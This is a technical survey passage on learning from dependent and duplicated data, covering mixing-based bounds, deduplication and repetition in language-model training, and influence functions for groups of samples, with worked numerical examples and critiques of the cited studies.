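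Theorists usually prove that a model can learn from such data by assuming mixing, which means that dependence fades as the gap in time grows. One measure of this dependence is the coefficient $\beta(k)$. Knowing the past changes the probabilities of events at least $k$ steps ahead, and $\beta(k)$ is the largest such change for each past, averaged over all possible pasts. It is zero for independent samples. Under exponential mixing, $\beta(k)$ is at most $Ce^{-ck}$ for some positive constants $C$ and $c$.

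The blocking argument uses this to replace a long dependent series with a shorter, nearly independent one. It cuts $n$ samples into $B$ blocks of length $b$ and keeps only the first sample of each. The probability of any event involving the kept samples then differs from its value for independent samples by at most

$$(B-1)\,\beta(b).$$

A theorem about iid data therefore applies to the $B$ kept samples, with a failure probability at most this much larger. Suppose there are 1,000 samples and $\beta(k)=2^{-k}$, so the dependence halves at every step.

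| Samples kept | Number kept | Largest difference from independence |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5th | 200 | No useful limit |
| Every 10th | 100 | 9.7% |
| Every 15th | 66 | 0.2% |
| Every 20th | 50 | 0.005% |

Keeping only every 20th sample makes the dependence negligible, but the guarantee becomes much weaker. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate measured on 1,000 independent samples is within 4.3 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability, for a model fixed in advance. The margin grows to 19 points with 50 samples.

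This count is much lower than an effective sample size based on the variance of an average, like the one for clusters. If the correlation between samples $k$ steps apart is $\rho^k$, that effective sample size is about $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. For 1,000 samples with $\rho=0.5$, this formula gives 333, while blocking gives 50. The two figures differ because the variance formula applies to a single average, while the blocking argument has to hold for any event.

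### What guarantees for dependent data assume

Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, applied blocking to convolutional networks that predict the next value of a series. In one example, with $\rho=0.8$ and input windows of 32 steps, about 18,000 training examples provide 230 blocks, whereas the variance formula gives 2,000. The resulting bounds were orders of magnitude larger than the gaps they measured between training and test error. The bounds also concern the error on the kept samples, but in practice people train on all the samples.

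Gahtan and Bronstein also argue that researchers should compare series with equal effective sample sizes instead of equal lengths. When they did so, strong dependence seemed to reduce the gap between test and training error. At an effective size of 2,000, the gap averaged 0.018 for $\rho=0.8$ and 0.074 for $\rho=0.2$. But the strongly dependent series was six times as long (18,000 points against 3,000), and a network may learn things from the extra points that the variance of an average doesn't capture. The evidence is also weaker than they report. They give a p-value below 0.001, but their means and standard deviations over 12 runs imply one just under 0.05. They also used the test error to decide when to stop training.

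Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh (2026) prove a more favourable result in *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*. For many regression models, including networks with a single hidden layer, the error approaches the lowest the model class can achieve, at the classical iid rate with the effective sample size in place of the actual one. The theorem allows some heavy-tailed data but requires a series whose distribution stays the same over time and whose dependence fades quickly enough.

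In practice the distribution often changes too. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) models a system that switches between calm and crisis. If a market enters a crisis with probability 0.02 a day and leaves it with probability 0.08, the formula requires blocks of 102 days. Twenty years of trading is about 5,000 days, or 49 blocks.

More data would increase that number, but it would not correct for a change in how common crises are. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time in calm periods and 30% in crises. If crises make up 5% of the training days and 25% of later days, its error rate rises by $0.20\times0.20$, or 4 percentage points, however long the training series is. Poudel tested this kind of calculation on 25 years of stock index data and found that it tracked the actual rise in error when it used the later share of crisis days,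 but not when it used estimates from the training period alone.

Deep Q-learning, a method for training an agent by trial and error, combines both problems. A neural network estimates the total future reward from each possible action. Each situation the agent encounters arises from the previous one, so consecutive samples are strongly dependent. To weaken this dependence, the method stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on small batches drawn from it. Earlier theory often treated these batches as iid.

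Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, drop that assumption. They use $\tau$-mixing, a weaker condition than $\beta$-mixing, which considers only how much the past changes the expected values of functions that vary gradually. Let $s$ be the smoothness of the function the network has to learn and $d$ its effective dimension, which can be an intrinsic dimension. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bounds on the error after $n$ samples are

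$$n^{-s/(2s+d)}\ \text{for iid samples},\qquad n^{-s/(2s+2d)}\ \text{for dependent samples}.$$

With $s=2$ and $d=4$, halving the first bound takes 16 times as much data, and halving the second takes 64 times as much. The second bound shrinks more slowly mainly because a measure of the network's complexity enters it squared. Halgryn and colleagues attribute the slower rate to a smaller effective sample size, but in their proof that size is about $n/\log n$, which would add only a logarithmic factor. They prove only an upper limit on the error, so a sharper proof might remove much of the difference.

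The theorem also requires the experience to come from an agent whose behaviour is fixed, whereas a learning agent keeps changing its behaviour. The batches must contain no repeats and stay in their original order, but the standard algorithm samples with replacement. In tests on three simple control and game environments, batches made from consecutive stretches of experience were less dependent than the original sequence, but not independent. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, dependence in the original sequence faded so slowly that exponential mixing was doubtful.

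### Detecting order in a dataset

All of these remedies require the analyst to know that the samples are dependent. Plot coordinates or the dates in a time series can reveal this, but many datasets are plain lists with neither. *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* (Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller, 2023) presents a test for whether samples close together in the list also tend to have similar features.

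The test finds each sample's ten nearest neighbours by their features and records how many places each neighbour is from the sample in the list. It compares these gaps with the gaps between all pairs of samples. In a list of 1,000, only about 2% of all pairs are within ten places of each other. If 30% of nearest neighbours are that close, the order of the list is evidently related to the features. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions, so here it would be at least 0.28. To see how large it could be by chance, Cummings and colleagues shuffle the list 25 times and recompute the statistic each time. Because 25 shuffles alone can't give a p-value below 1/26, or about 0.04, the researchers fit a smooth curve to the shuffled results. Very small p-values therefore depend on the shape of that curve.

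In simulations with 1,000 points, the test detected a gradual drift, a sudden change in spread, and dependence between successive points. Two alternative methods each missed at least one of these. The test also worked on photographs from CIFAR10, which Cummings and colleagues compared using features from a pretrained network. In one trial they put 250 aeroplane pictures in the middle of 2,500 otherwise random images. The test gave low p-values in almost every run, and a score for each image showed where the unusual block was.

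A low p-value does not show whether the distribution drifted or the samples influenced each other, and the two problems have different remedies. For drift, Cummings and colleagues recommend testing on the most recent samples instead of a random selection. The test also uses only the features, so it can miss a change in how the labels depend on them.

The test's main weakness is that it misses any dependence that the order of the data does not reflect. It checks for exchangeability, and shuffling makes any dataset exchangeable. If the African forest squares were listed one concession after another, the test would probably detect their dependence. After a shuffle it would not detect it, although a random split would leak just as much as before. An analyst who still had the coordinates could repeat the comparison using distances in kilometres instead of positions in the list. Text collections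 often have no comparable record, and the test would miss copies of a document scattered at random through one.

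## Repeated and near-identical documents in language model training

Web text collections contain many copies, because news sites carry the same articles and many pages use the same template with different names and dates. The order of a shuffled collection doesn't show which documents are copies, so researchers look for them in the text itself. Removing copies is called deduplication. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that what counts as a copy depends on the model, and that the harm from copies depends on how they are distributed as well as on how many there are.

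### Finding copies in web text

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four English text collections for duplicates. In C4, a collection of 360 million web pages, one 61-word text about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the validation set.

They used two methods. The first finds every run of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. It sorts all positions in the collection alphabetically by the text that starts there, which puts repeated passages next to each other, so a single scan finds them all. The second method looks for near-duplicates, such as two flight advertisements that differ only in their cities and months. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five tokens and estimates $s$, the number of distinct sequences that two documents share divided by the number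 that occur in either. Checking every pair of documents would take too long, so a hashing technique (MinHash) picks out a pair for closer comparison with probability

$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450}.$$

With the settings Lee and colleagues used, MinHash has a 99.5% chance of flagging two documents as a potential match if their Jaccard similarity $s$ is 0.8, but only a 1.6% chance if $s=0.6$. They then linked the confirmed matches and treated each connected component as one cluster. The largest cluster in C4 had 250,933 pages.

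Near-duplicates made up 3% of the training pages in C4 and 14% in RealNews, a collection of news articles. About 5% of C4's validation pages and 14% of RealNews's had a near-duplicate in the training set, so the validation data was not independent of the training data, as also happens with randomly chosen forest plots. When models with 1.5 billion parameters were trained on the original C4, more than 1% of the tokens they generated without a prompt belonged to passages copied from the training data. Models trained on the deduplicated data copied a tenth as much and predicted new text at least as well.

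According to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), deduplication reduced memorisation of passages that had occurred up to about 100 times in the original data, but not of passages that had occurred more often, probably because any practical definition of a duplicate misses some copies. A translation is an extreme case because it shares almost no five-token sequences with the original, so $s$ is close to zero and MinHash will almost certainly miss the pair. Documents with the same meaning but different wording are called semantic duplicates.

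### When a translation acts like a copy

Whether semantic duplicates matter depends on whether a model learns the same thing from each. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing gradients. A model's loss on a document measures how badly it predicts each next token, and the gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each of the model's weights. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so two documents with the same gradient change the model in the same way. The paper measures how closely two gradients agree by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles.

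The researchers took 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, an already deduplicated web collection, and translated each into Chinese, French and German. They also made versions with superficial changes, such as deleting 5% of the words or capitalising every other letter. For comparison, they paired unrelated English documents.

In weaker models, several kinds of altered document were no closer to their originals than unrelated documents were. The gradients mostly reflected language and capitalisation. In stronger models, the altered versions were consistently closer to their originals. This gap grew during training, and larger models reached a given gap in fewer training steps.

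To explain this, Kazdan and colleagues divide each gradient into a part common to all documents, a part common to documents with the same meaning, and a part specific to the wording. A model that has not yet connected German words with English ones mainly learns German vocabulary and spelling from a German text. Once it represents the two languages similarly, correcting a factual error in one requires much the same update as correcting it in the other. Let $p$ be the share of the gradient's variance that comes from meaning, after subtracting the part common to all documents. The experiment suggests that $p$ rises as models improve.

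However, a translation can be easy to tell from an unrelated document without being close to a copy. Suppose unrelated pairs have a similarity of 0.2 and translated pairs 0.3, with little variation in either group. One could then tell the two kinds of pair apart almost every time, but under this division of the gradient, $p$ would be only $(0.3-0.2)/(1-0.2)$, or about 0.13.

### Near neighbours in a growing collection

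Kazdan and colleagues next asked how common semantic duplicates are. They used an embedding model, which turns a document into a list of numbers, to place 190 million documents from the same collection on a high-dimensional sphere. They then drew random subsets of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour.

If the documents were spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface, the average gap between this similarity and 1 would shrink as $N^{-2/d}$ in a subset of $N$ documents. By the covering argument, the spacing shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$, and the gap is half the squared distance. The measured gap followed such a power law up to about a million documents but fell much faster above 10 million. Kazdan and colleagues conclude that large collections contain many more semantic duplicates than one would expect from small samples.

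Part of the acceleration may come from sampling. Suppose a tenth of the 190 million documents have exactly one twin. In a random subset of a million, only about one document in 1,900 has its twin present, but in a subset of 100 million, about one in 19 does. The gap can therefore start to fall quickly as the subset grows, even if twins are equally common throughout the collection.

The same analysis of Recycling-the-Web, a collection of 44 million machine-written documents, found the departure from the power law in subsets about ten times smaller. Kazdan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in synthetic text. But the collection is also 4.3 times smaller, so if twins were equally common in both collections, they would show up in subsets 4.3 times smaller. Lower diversity may explain only the rest of the difference, and other synthetic collections may behave differently.

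### The effective sample size of a text collection

Duplicates reduce the effective sample size, and Kazdan and colleagues derive by how much. Suppose $n$ documents are independent random draws from a pool of $K$ equally common meanings. Let the gradients of documents with the same meaning have correlation $p$, and those of other documents none. Each document has on average $(n-1)/K$ companions with the same meaning. Putting this number in place of $m-1$ in the formula for clustered surveys gives

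$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+p(n-1)/K}.$$

For a pool of one million meanings, the results are:

| Documents drawn | Effective sample size, $p=0.1$ | Effective sample size, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.91 million | 0.53 million |
| 10 million | 5 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 9.1 million | 1.1 million |
| No limit | 10 million | 1.1 million |

The effective sample size cannot exceed $K/p$. If $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as models improve, the effective size of the same 10 million documents falls from 5 million independent documents to 1 million. A stronger model may still learn more from each document, but additional documents stop helping it sooner.

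The draws in this calculation are iid, since each document is picked independently from the same pool, yet most of the documents are redundant. They are correlated as samples of language because the pool is itself only a sample of everything that people might write. The $n$ draws count as $n$ independent samples of the pool, but as far fewer for a developer who wants a model of language in general, because further draws cannot add meanings that the pool lacks.

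When some meanings are more common than others, $K$ becomes $1/\sum_z w_z^2$, where $w_z$ is the share of documents with meaning $z$. If one meaning makes up 1% of the documents, $K$ is at most 10,000, whatever the rest of the collection contains.

Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn with replacement from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small models did about as well as usual even with small pools, but larger models fell increasingly behind models trained on almost entirely unique text. Extrapolating from the small models would therefore have underestimated the loss of the large ones. The larger models also trained on more documents, which repeated each one more often, so only part of the growing gap can be due to a higher $p$.

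The pool size $K$ is unknown for a real collection, but one can estimate it from nearest neighbours. Suppose that in a sample of $N=10^6$ documents, the average similarity between a document and its nearest neighbour is 0.76. If this similarity is 1 for documents with an exact copy in the sample and averages 0.70 for the rest, then about $q=(0.76-0.70)/(1-0.70)=20\%$ of the documents have a copy, and $K\approx (N-1)/(-\log(1-q))$, or about 4.5 million. A formula fitted to the training runs predicted the loss with an average error of 0.90% when $K$ was estimated this way, and 0.77% when the true pool size was used.

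These runs used exact repeats because Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates. They regard exact repeats as a worst case. The harm from semantic duplicates in a large model is therefore inferred from the gradients. Training such a model with and without semantic duplicates would test this directly.

### Repeating a tenth of the training data

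Real training sets are mostly unique text with some copies left over. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, imitated this by filling 90% of each model's training tokens with documents that appeared once and 10% with documents from a small pool that appeared $R$ times each, shuffled in among the others. They varied $R$ for six model sizes from 34 to 344 million parameters, so the repeated 10% ranged from many documents repeated a few times to a few documents repeated thousands of times.

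The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the smallest model did worst when a pool of about 50,000 tokens appeared roughly 1,400 times, and the largest did worst when a pool of about 4.5 million tokens appeared about 155 times. At the worst repeat count, the loss was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repeats.

Those percentages look small, but loss falls slowly as compute increases. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted the curve

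$$L(C)=2.365+6.647\times10^{5}\,C^{-0.317}$$

to six runs without repeats, where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. According to this curve, the largest model in its worst case did only as well as a run without repeats that used 67% of the compute. For the smallest model the figure was 81%. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the cost would have been around 10%, so the repeats must have done active harm.

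The exact figures are uncertain. The three-parameter curve is fitted to six points, and a 1% change in the gap between a model's loss and the fitted floor of 2.365 changes the compute figure by about 3%. Chudnovsky and colleagues trained one model per setting, and many of the peaks were broad. They consider the existence of a peak more reliable than the exact figures.

Across all of Chudnovsky and colleagues' runs, the size of the most damaging pool grew as $C^{0.93}$, slightly more slowly than compute. Between the smallest and largest models, compute rose about 100-fold and the most damaging pool about 90-fold. Training tokens rose only tenfold, so that pool became a larger share of the data. The most damaging repeat count was fitted as $2.31\times10^{10}N^{-0.96}$ for $N$ parameters, which would fall to 2 at about 30 billion parameters. That is nearly 90 times the size of the largest model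 tested, and they advise against treating the fit as exact for very large models.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic found a similar peak. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models of different sizes on 100 billion tokens each. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well as one with 400 million. The damage peaked when the model's error on the repeated text approached zero, and the researchers suspect that memorising this text used up much of the model's capacity. With 3% repeated data at the most harmful number of repeats, models did as well on ordinary text as models 1.15 times smaller, but on a test of copying a paragraph that had already appeared several times, they did only as well as models up to three times smaller.

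### Why the damage peaks in the middle

Chudnovsky and colleagues argue that such a peak can occur without a neural network. They consider a linear regression in which the label depends on many features but the model sees only some of them. The hidden features act as noise. In $r$ different examples this noise is independent and partly cancels, so the variance of its sum is proportional to $r$. In $r$ copies of one example it is identical, and the variance is proportional to $r^2$. The expected extra error on new data is proportional to

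$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left[M^{-2}\,(A+r^2B)\right],\qquad M=A+rB,$$

where $A$ is the sum of $xx^{\top}$ over the unique examples, $B$ is the same sum over one copy of each repeated example, and $x$ lists the visible features.

A simpler case shows where the peak comes from. Suppose a model has to estimate one number for each of 100 topics by averaging examples, and each example equals its topic's number plus noise of variance 1. Every topic has 90 unique examples, which fill 9,000 of the 10,000 places in the training set, and repeated examples fill the other 1,000. If a topic has one additional example that appears $r$ times, the expected squared error for that topic is $(90+r^2)/(90+r)^2$. Topics without repeats have an error of 1/90, or 0.011.

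| Copies of each repeated example | Topics affected | Error in those topics | Average error over all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repeats) | – | – | 0.010 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.280 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.842 | 0.019 |

Ten copies have little effect because the 90 unique examples outweigh them. A thousand copies ruin the estimate for one topic but leave the other 99 intact. A hundred copies do the most harm because they outweigh the unique examples and fit in ten topics.

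The effective sample size does not predict this peak. If a tenth of the documents appear $R$ times and copies count as fully redundant, the formula gives $n/(0.9+0.1R)$, which is about $n/16$ for 155 repeats and $n/300$ for 3,000. More concentrated repeats should therefore always do more harm, but the language models partly recovered. The formula applies to a single average, whereas a model's errors in one topic need not spread to others. It also assumes that every copy has an equally large gradient, but once a model has memorised a text, its loss there is close to zero and further copies hardly change the weights.

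In simulations of the full regression, models given more features did worst with larger repeated pools, as the larger language models did. The simulated errors agreed with the formula, which confirms the algebra. It is less certain that language models deteriorate for the same reason, and limited capacity remains a possible explanation.

### Several passes over the whole collection

Repeating everything a few times does much less harm than repeating a small part many times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four passes (epochs) over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model after one pass over 178 billion tokens. From several hundred runs, they estimated that $R$ passes over $U$ unique tokens are worth

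$$U\left[1+15\left(1-e^{-(R-1)/15}\right)\right]$$

fresh tokens. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the unique data, 16 passes 10.5 times, and no number of passes more than 16 times.

*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes how developers have moved from single passes over strictly deduplicated text towards planned reuse of data as high-quality text has become scarce. It cites the language model Phi-4, whose developers reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic data.

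In September 2026, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, offered an explanation for the apparently conflicting results. They compared repeated runs with runs of the same length on fresh data, using models with 23 to 361 million parameters. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

$$0.0203\,z^{1.07},\qquad z=\frac{(R-1)N}{U},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) had already used the same ratio. Four passes with 20 training tokens per parameter in total give $z=0.6$ and an extra loss of only about 0.01. For the most damaging pool in the largest model of Chudnovsky and colleagues, $z$ is about 12,000 when calculated for the pool alone. The formula does not extend to such cases, and Chai and Xiong found that partial repetition costs less than it implies, but the two kinds of experiment clearly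 lie far apart.

Each token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong also found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same data. In the 2023 formula, extra passes never raise the loss, so it cannot represent this result.

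The best number of passes depends on whether the data grow with the model. With the data fixed at one billion unique tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique web text grew in proportion to the model, it stayed close to 4. Showing the model each portion of the data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats out. Code tolerated less repetition than prose. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a common method of limiting overfitting that makes repetition less harmful, so other training recipes may allow more passes.

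Changing the text slightly on each pass can also help. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes this as a way to slow the shift from generalising to memorising. Chai and Xiong tested one version, splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass. This lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte after 16 passes but raised it slightly with four passes or fewer.

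Another option is to train several models on the same data and average their predictions. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, published in November, trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens and found that the loss on new text was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes, with larger models reaching this point sooner. Averaging four models reduced the later rise. At equal compute, it also beat a single model of twice the width by 0.16 nats per token, which means that the average gave the correct next token about 17% more probability. In the simplified model that Yang and colleagues analyse, the expected error of an average of $E$ models is

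$$S+\frac{V}{E},$$

where $V$ is the part that differs from model to model and $S$ is the part they share. More models reduce only $V/E$. The shared part includes the error that comes from training on the same limited data, and reducing that requires new documents.

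## Why the influence of a group is not the sum of its parts

Copies in the training data also make it hard to tell which samples a model depends on, because removing one copy leaves the others in place. Suppose we fit a line by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and two copies of (10, 4). The first four points lie on a line with slope 1, but the two copies lower the slope to 0.25.

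| Points removed | Slope | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | – |
| One copy of (10, 4) | 0.28 | +0.03 |
| The point (1, 1) | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Both copies of (10, 4) | 1.00 | +0.75 |

Removing either copy alone changes the slope by 0.03, but removing both changes it by 0.75, not 0.06. Ranking points by their individual effects would also misidentify the main cause of the low slope. The point (1, 1) would rank first, with more than twice the effect of either copy, even though the copies keep the slope so far below 1.

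Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the exact ratio for linear regression. If a point with leverage $h$ occurs $c$ times, removing all its copies has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. Here $h=0.479$ and $c=2$, so the ratio is 25. It grows without limit as the copies' combined leverage $ch$ approaches 1, which means that the other points have almost no say in the fitted value there.

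The interaction arises in training, when both copies act on the same slope, so it can occur even if the samples are iid.

### Where the additive scores come from

Retraining a large model after every possible removal would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an older shortcut from statistics into machine learning. Suppose training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ over $n$ samples. Now give one sample $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$ the gradient of the whole objective is still zero:

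$$\frac1n\sum_i\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where the loss curves steeply, the other samples resist any movement and the weights shift only a little. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$. For any target $f$ that depends on the weights, such as the loss on one test sample, the predicted change is therefore

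$$f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

For a group, the same steps replace the single gradient with the sum of the members' gradients and leave $H$ and $\nabla f$ unchanged. The group's score is therefore exactly the sum of its members' scores. The scores add because the method extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in weight to full removal, but the actual effect of removing the group may not be linear.

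In the example with two copies, the influence function gives each copy a score of 0.016. We can see where the straight line fails by lowering the weight of both copies gradually instead of deleting them:

| Weight left on each copy | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual slope | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.280 | 0.455 | 1.000 |
| Slope predicted by adding the scores | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.266 | 0.278 | 0.281 |

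Nearly three-quarters of the change comes from removing the last tenth of the weight. Influence scores are therefore useful for predicting the effect of reweighting samples slightly, but not of deleting a whole cluster. The Hessian in the formula includes the curvature that the copies contribute, and deleting the copies removes that curvature.

The approximation often works for single samples. Koh and Liang (2017) removed individual images from MNIST, retrained a simple linear classifier each time, and found that the predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested groups of up to a quarter of the training data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They built 1,700 groups for each of five datasets, most of them made up of similar samples. The summed scores usually underestimated the actual effect of removing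 a group, sometimes badly, but they ranked the groups well by effect, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99.

That good ranking was observed empirically on those datasets and models. Koh and colleagues also constructed data on which the summed score and a more accurate estimate have opposite signs. All their models were linear classifiers, and they did not establish whether neural networks would behave the same way.

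### Finding the group that matters most

Single scores can miss an influential group, but checking every group directly is slow. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 samples from 100, and checking them all at a microsecond each would take 200 days. A greedy search is much faster. It removes the most influential sample, recomputes the scores and repeats. This accounts for some interactions between samples, but it cannot undo an early choice. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five points in which the best group of three excludes the most influential single point, so the greedy search goes wrong at its first step.

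Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast exact method for one kind of target, the slope of a regression on a single variable. Let $\tilde x_i$ be a sample's distance from the average $x$, and $r_i$ its label minus the fitted value. With the averages held fixed, removing a group $S$ raises the slope by

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}\tilde x_i^2},\qquad w_i=-\tilde x_i r_i.$$

The numerator is a sum over the removed samples, but the denominator shrinks with each removal, which magnifies the effect of the numerator. To find the best group of size $k$, the algorithm starts with an estimate $\eta$ of the ratio, takes the $k$ samples with the largest $w_i+\eta\,\tilde x_i^2$, computes the actual ratio for that group, and uses it as the next estimate. It stops when the group no longer changes.

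Suppose we want the best pair in the example. With $\eta=0$, the point (4, 4) and the two copies all score 1.25, so the algorithm might start with (4, 4) and one copy. Their ratio is 0.046. With that as the new $\eta$, each copy scores 2.4 and (4, 4) scores 1.3, so the algorithm switches to both copies and keeps that pair. In the researchers' benchmarks, the algorithm needed a median of three rounds and took less than 0.2 seconds to pick 100,000 samples out of a million.

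It finds the right pair here, but it gives a rise of 0.083 instead of 0.75 because it doesn't recompute the averages after the removal. "Exact" therefore refers to the simplified problem. The error should be much smaller when only a few samples out of thousands are removed.

Konrad and Kuschnig applied the method to seven randomised trials of microcredit, each with at least 961 observations. Removing a single observation reverses the sign of the estimated average effect in two trials, and removing 15 is enough in all seven. Greedy search often came close to the largest possible change, but with a different set of observations. In a trial from Mongolia, one early choice kept it below the largest possible change from then on.

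Interactions can also reduce a group's effect. Hu and colleagues show that two samples can each have a large positive effect when removed alone, while removing both has less effect than removing just one. They call this cancellation. When it occurs, deleting the two highest-scoring samples gives a worse result than deleting only the top one.

### Redundant and complementary samples

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the cheap estimate of how the weights move but stop treating the target as a straight line. Let $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$, which is proportional to the weight shift that sample $i$ causes, and let $u_S$ be the sum of these over a group $S$. The predicted effect of adding the group to the training data is

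$$-\frac1n\nabla f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S,$$

where $H_f$ is the Hessian of the target. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second is a sum over all pairs in the group of $\kappa(a,b)=u_a^{\top}H_f\,u_b$, including each sample paired with itself. When the target is a loss, a positive $\kappa$ for two different samples means that they are partly redundant, and a negative one means that together they do better than their separate effects would suggest.

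Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, which is currently 0, and its test loss is $(\theta-3)^2$, so the loss is 9. Each of two similar samples would move the weight by 2. Adding one reduces the loss to 1. Adding both moves the weight to 4, past the optimum, and the loss is still 1, so the second sample gives no further improvement. The first-order scores predict a fall of 12 for each sample and 24 for the pair, both more than the entire loss. The second-order term for the pair is 16, and including it gives the correct change, $-24+16=-8$.

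For a classifier with two classes (logistic regression), Heo and colleagues work out the sign of the interaction. Let $\sigma_a$ be the predicted probability that sample $a$ belongs to class 1, and $y_a$ its true label, 0 or 1. Then

$$\kappa(a,b)=(\sigma_a-y_a)(\sigma_b-y_b)\,\langle x_a,x_b\rangle,$$

where the last factor measures how similar the two inputs are, in a geometry that depends on the model and the target. The factor $\sigma-y$ is positive for every sample of class 0 and negative for every sample of class 1. Two similar inputs with the same label are therefore redundant, while two similar inputs with different labels complement each other. This makes sense if we think of a spam filter. A second copy of a fraudulent bank message adds little, but a genuine message from the same bank helps the filter to learn what gives the fraud away. Topological influence scores use only the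 distances between inputs, so they can't tell these two cases apart.

"Complementary" here means that the combined effect is better than the sum of the separate effects, though it may still not be good. If two identical inputs have opposite labels and the model gives each class a probability of one half, their shifts cancel exactly and the model learns nothing from the pair. The pair still counts as complementary because its interaction is negative.

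The interaction term also can't explain the example with two copies. The target there is the slope, which is one of the model's weights, so $H_f$ is zero and the interaction term vanishes. The error comes from the other half of the estimate, the predicted change in the weights. Heo and colleagues suggest that missing interactions explain why summed scores underestimate the effect of similar samples, and they cite Hu and colleagues. But the targets in that earlier analysis are also linear, so the two papers describe different reasons for the same failure.

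In 2020, Basu, You and Feizi proposed a second-order correction to the movement of the weights. Heo and colleagues compared it with their own correction, an interaction term, on six pairs of datasets and models, including two regression tasks. The pairs ranged from a linear classifier on MNIST to a neural network on CIFAR10. They made groups of similar samples, removed each group, retrained from scratch, and compared the actual change in test loss with the estimates. The summed scores ranked the groups well on MNIST, but on the hardest pairs their correlation with the actual changes was close to zero. Adding the interaction term gave the best ranking in all six cases and raised the correlation by up to 0.67. The 2020 correction was unstable, and combining it with the interaction term either changed the results little or made them much worse. So the high correlations reported in 2019 don't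 carry over to neural networks and groups of near-copies.

### Why the top scorers make a poor training set

When developers use influence scores to decide what to train on, keeping the highest-scoring samples tends to select near-copies, because similar samples have similar gradients and hence similar scores. Heo and colleagues saw this when they selected from 5,000 MNIST images. In small selections, the top-scoring images came from only a few of the ten digits, and a network trained on them did worse than one trained on a random selection, which contains every digit in roughly the right proportion.

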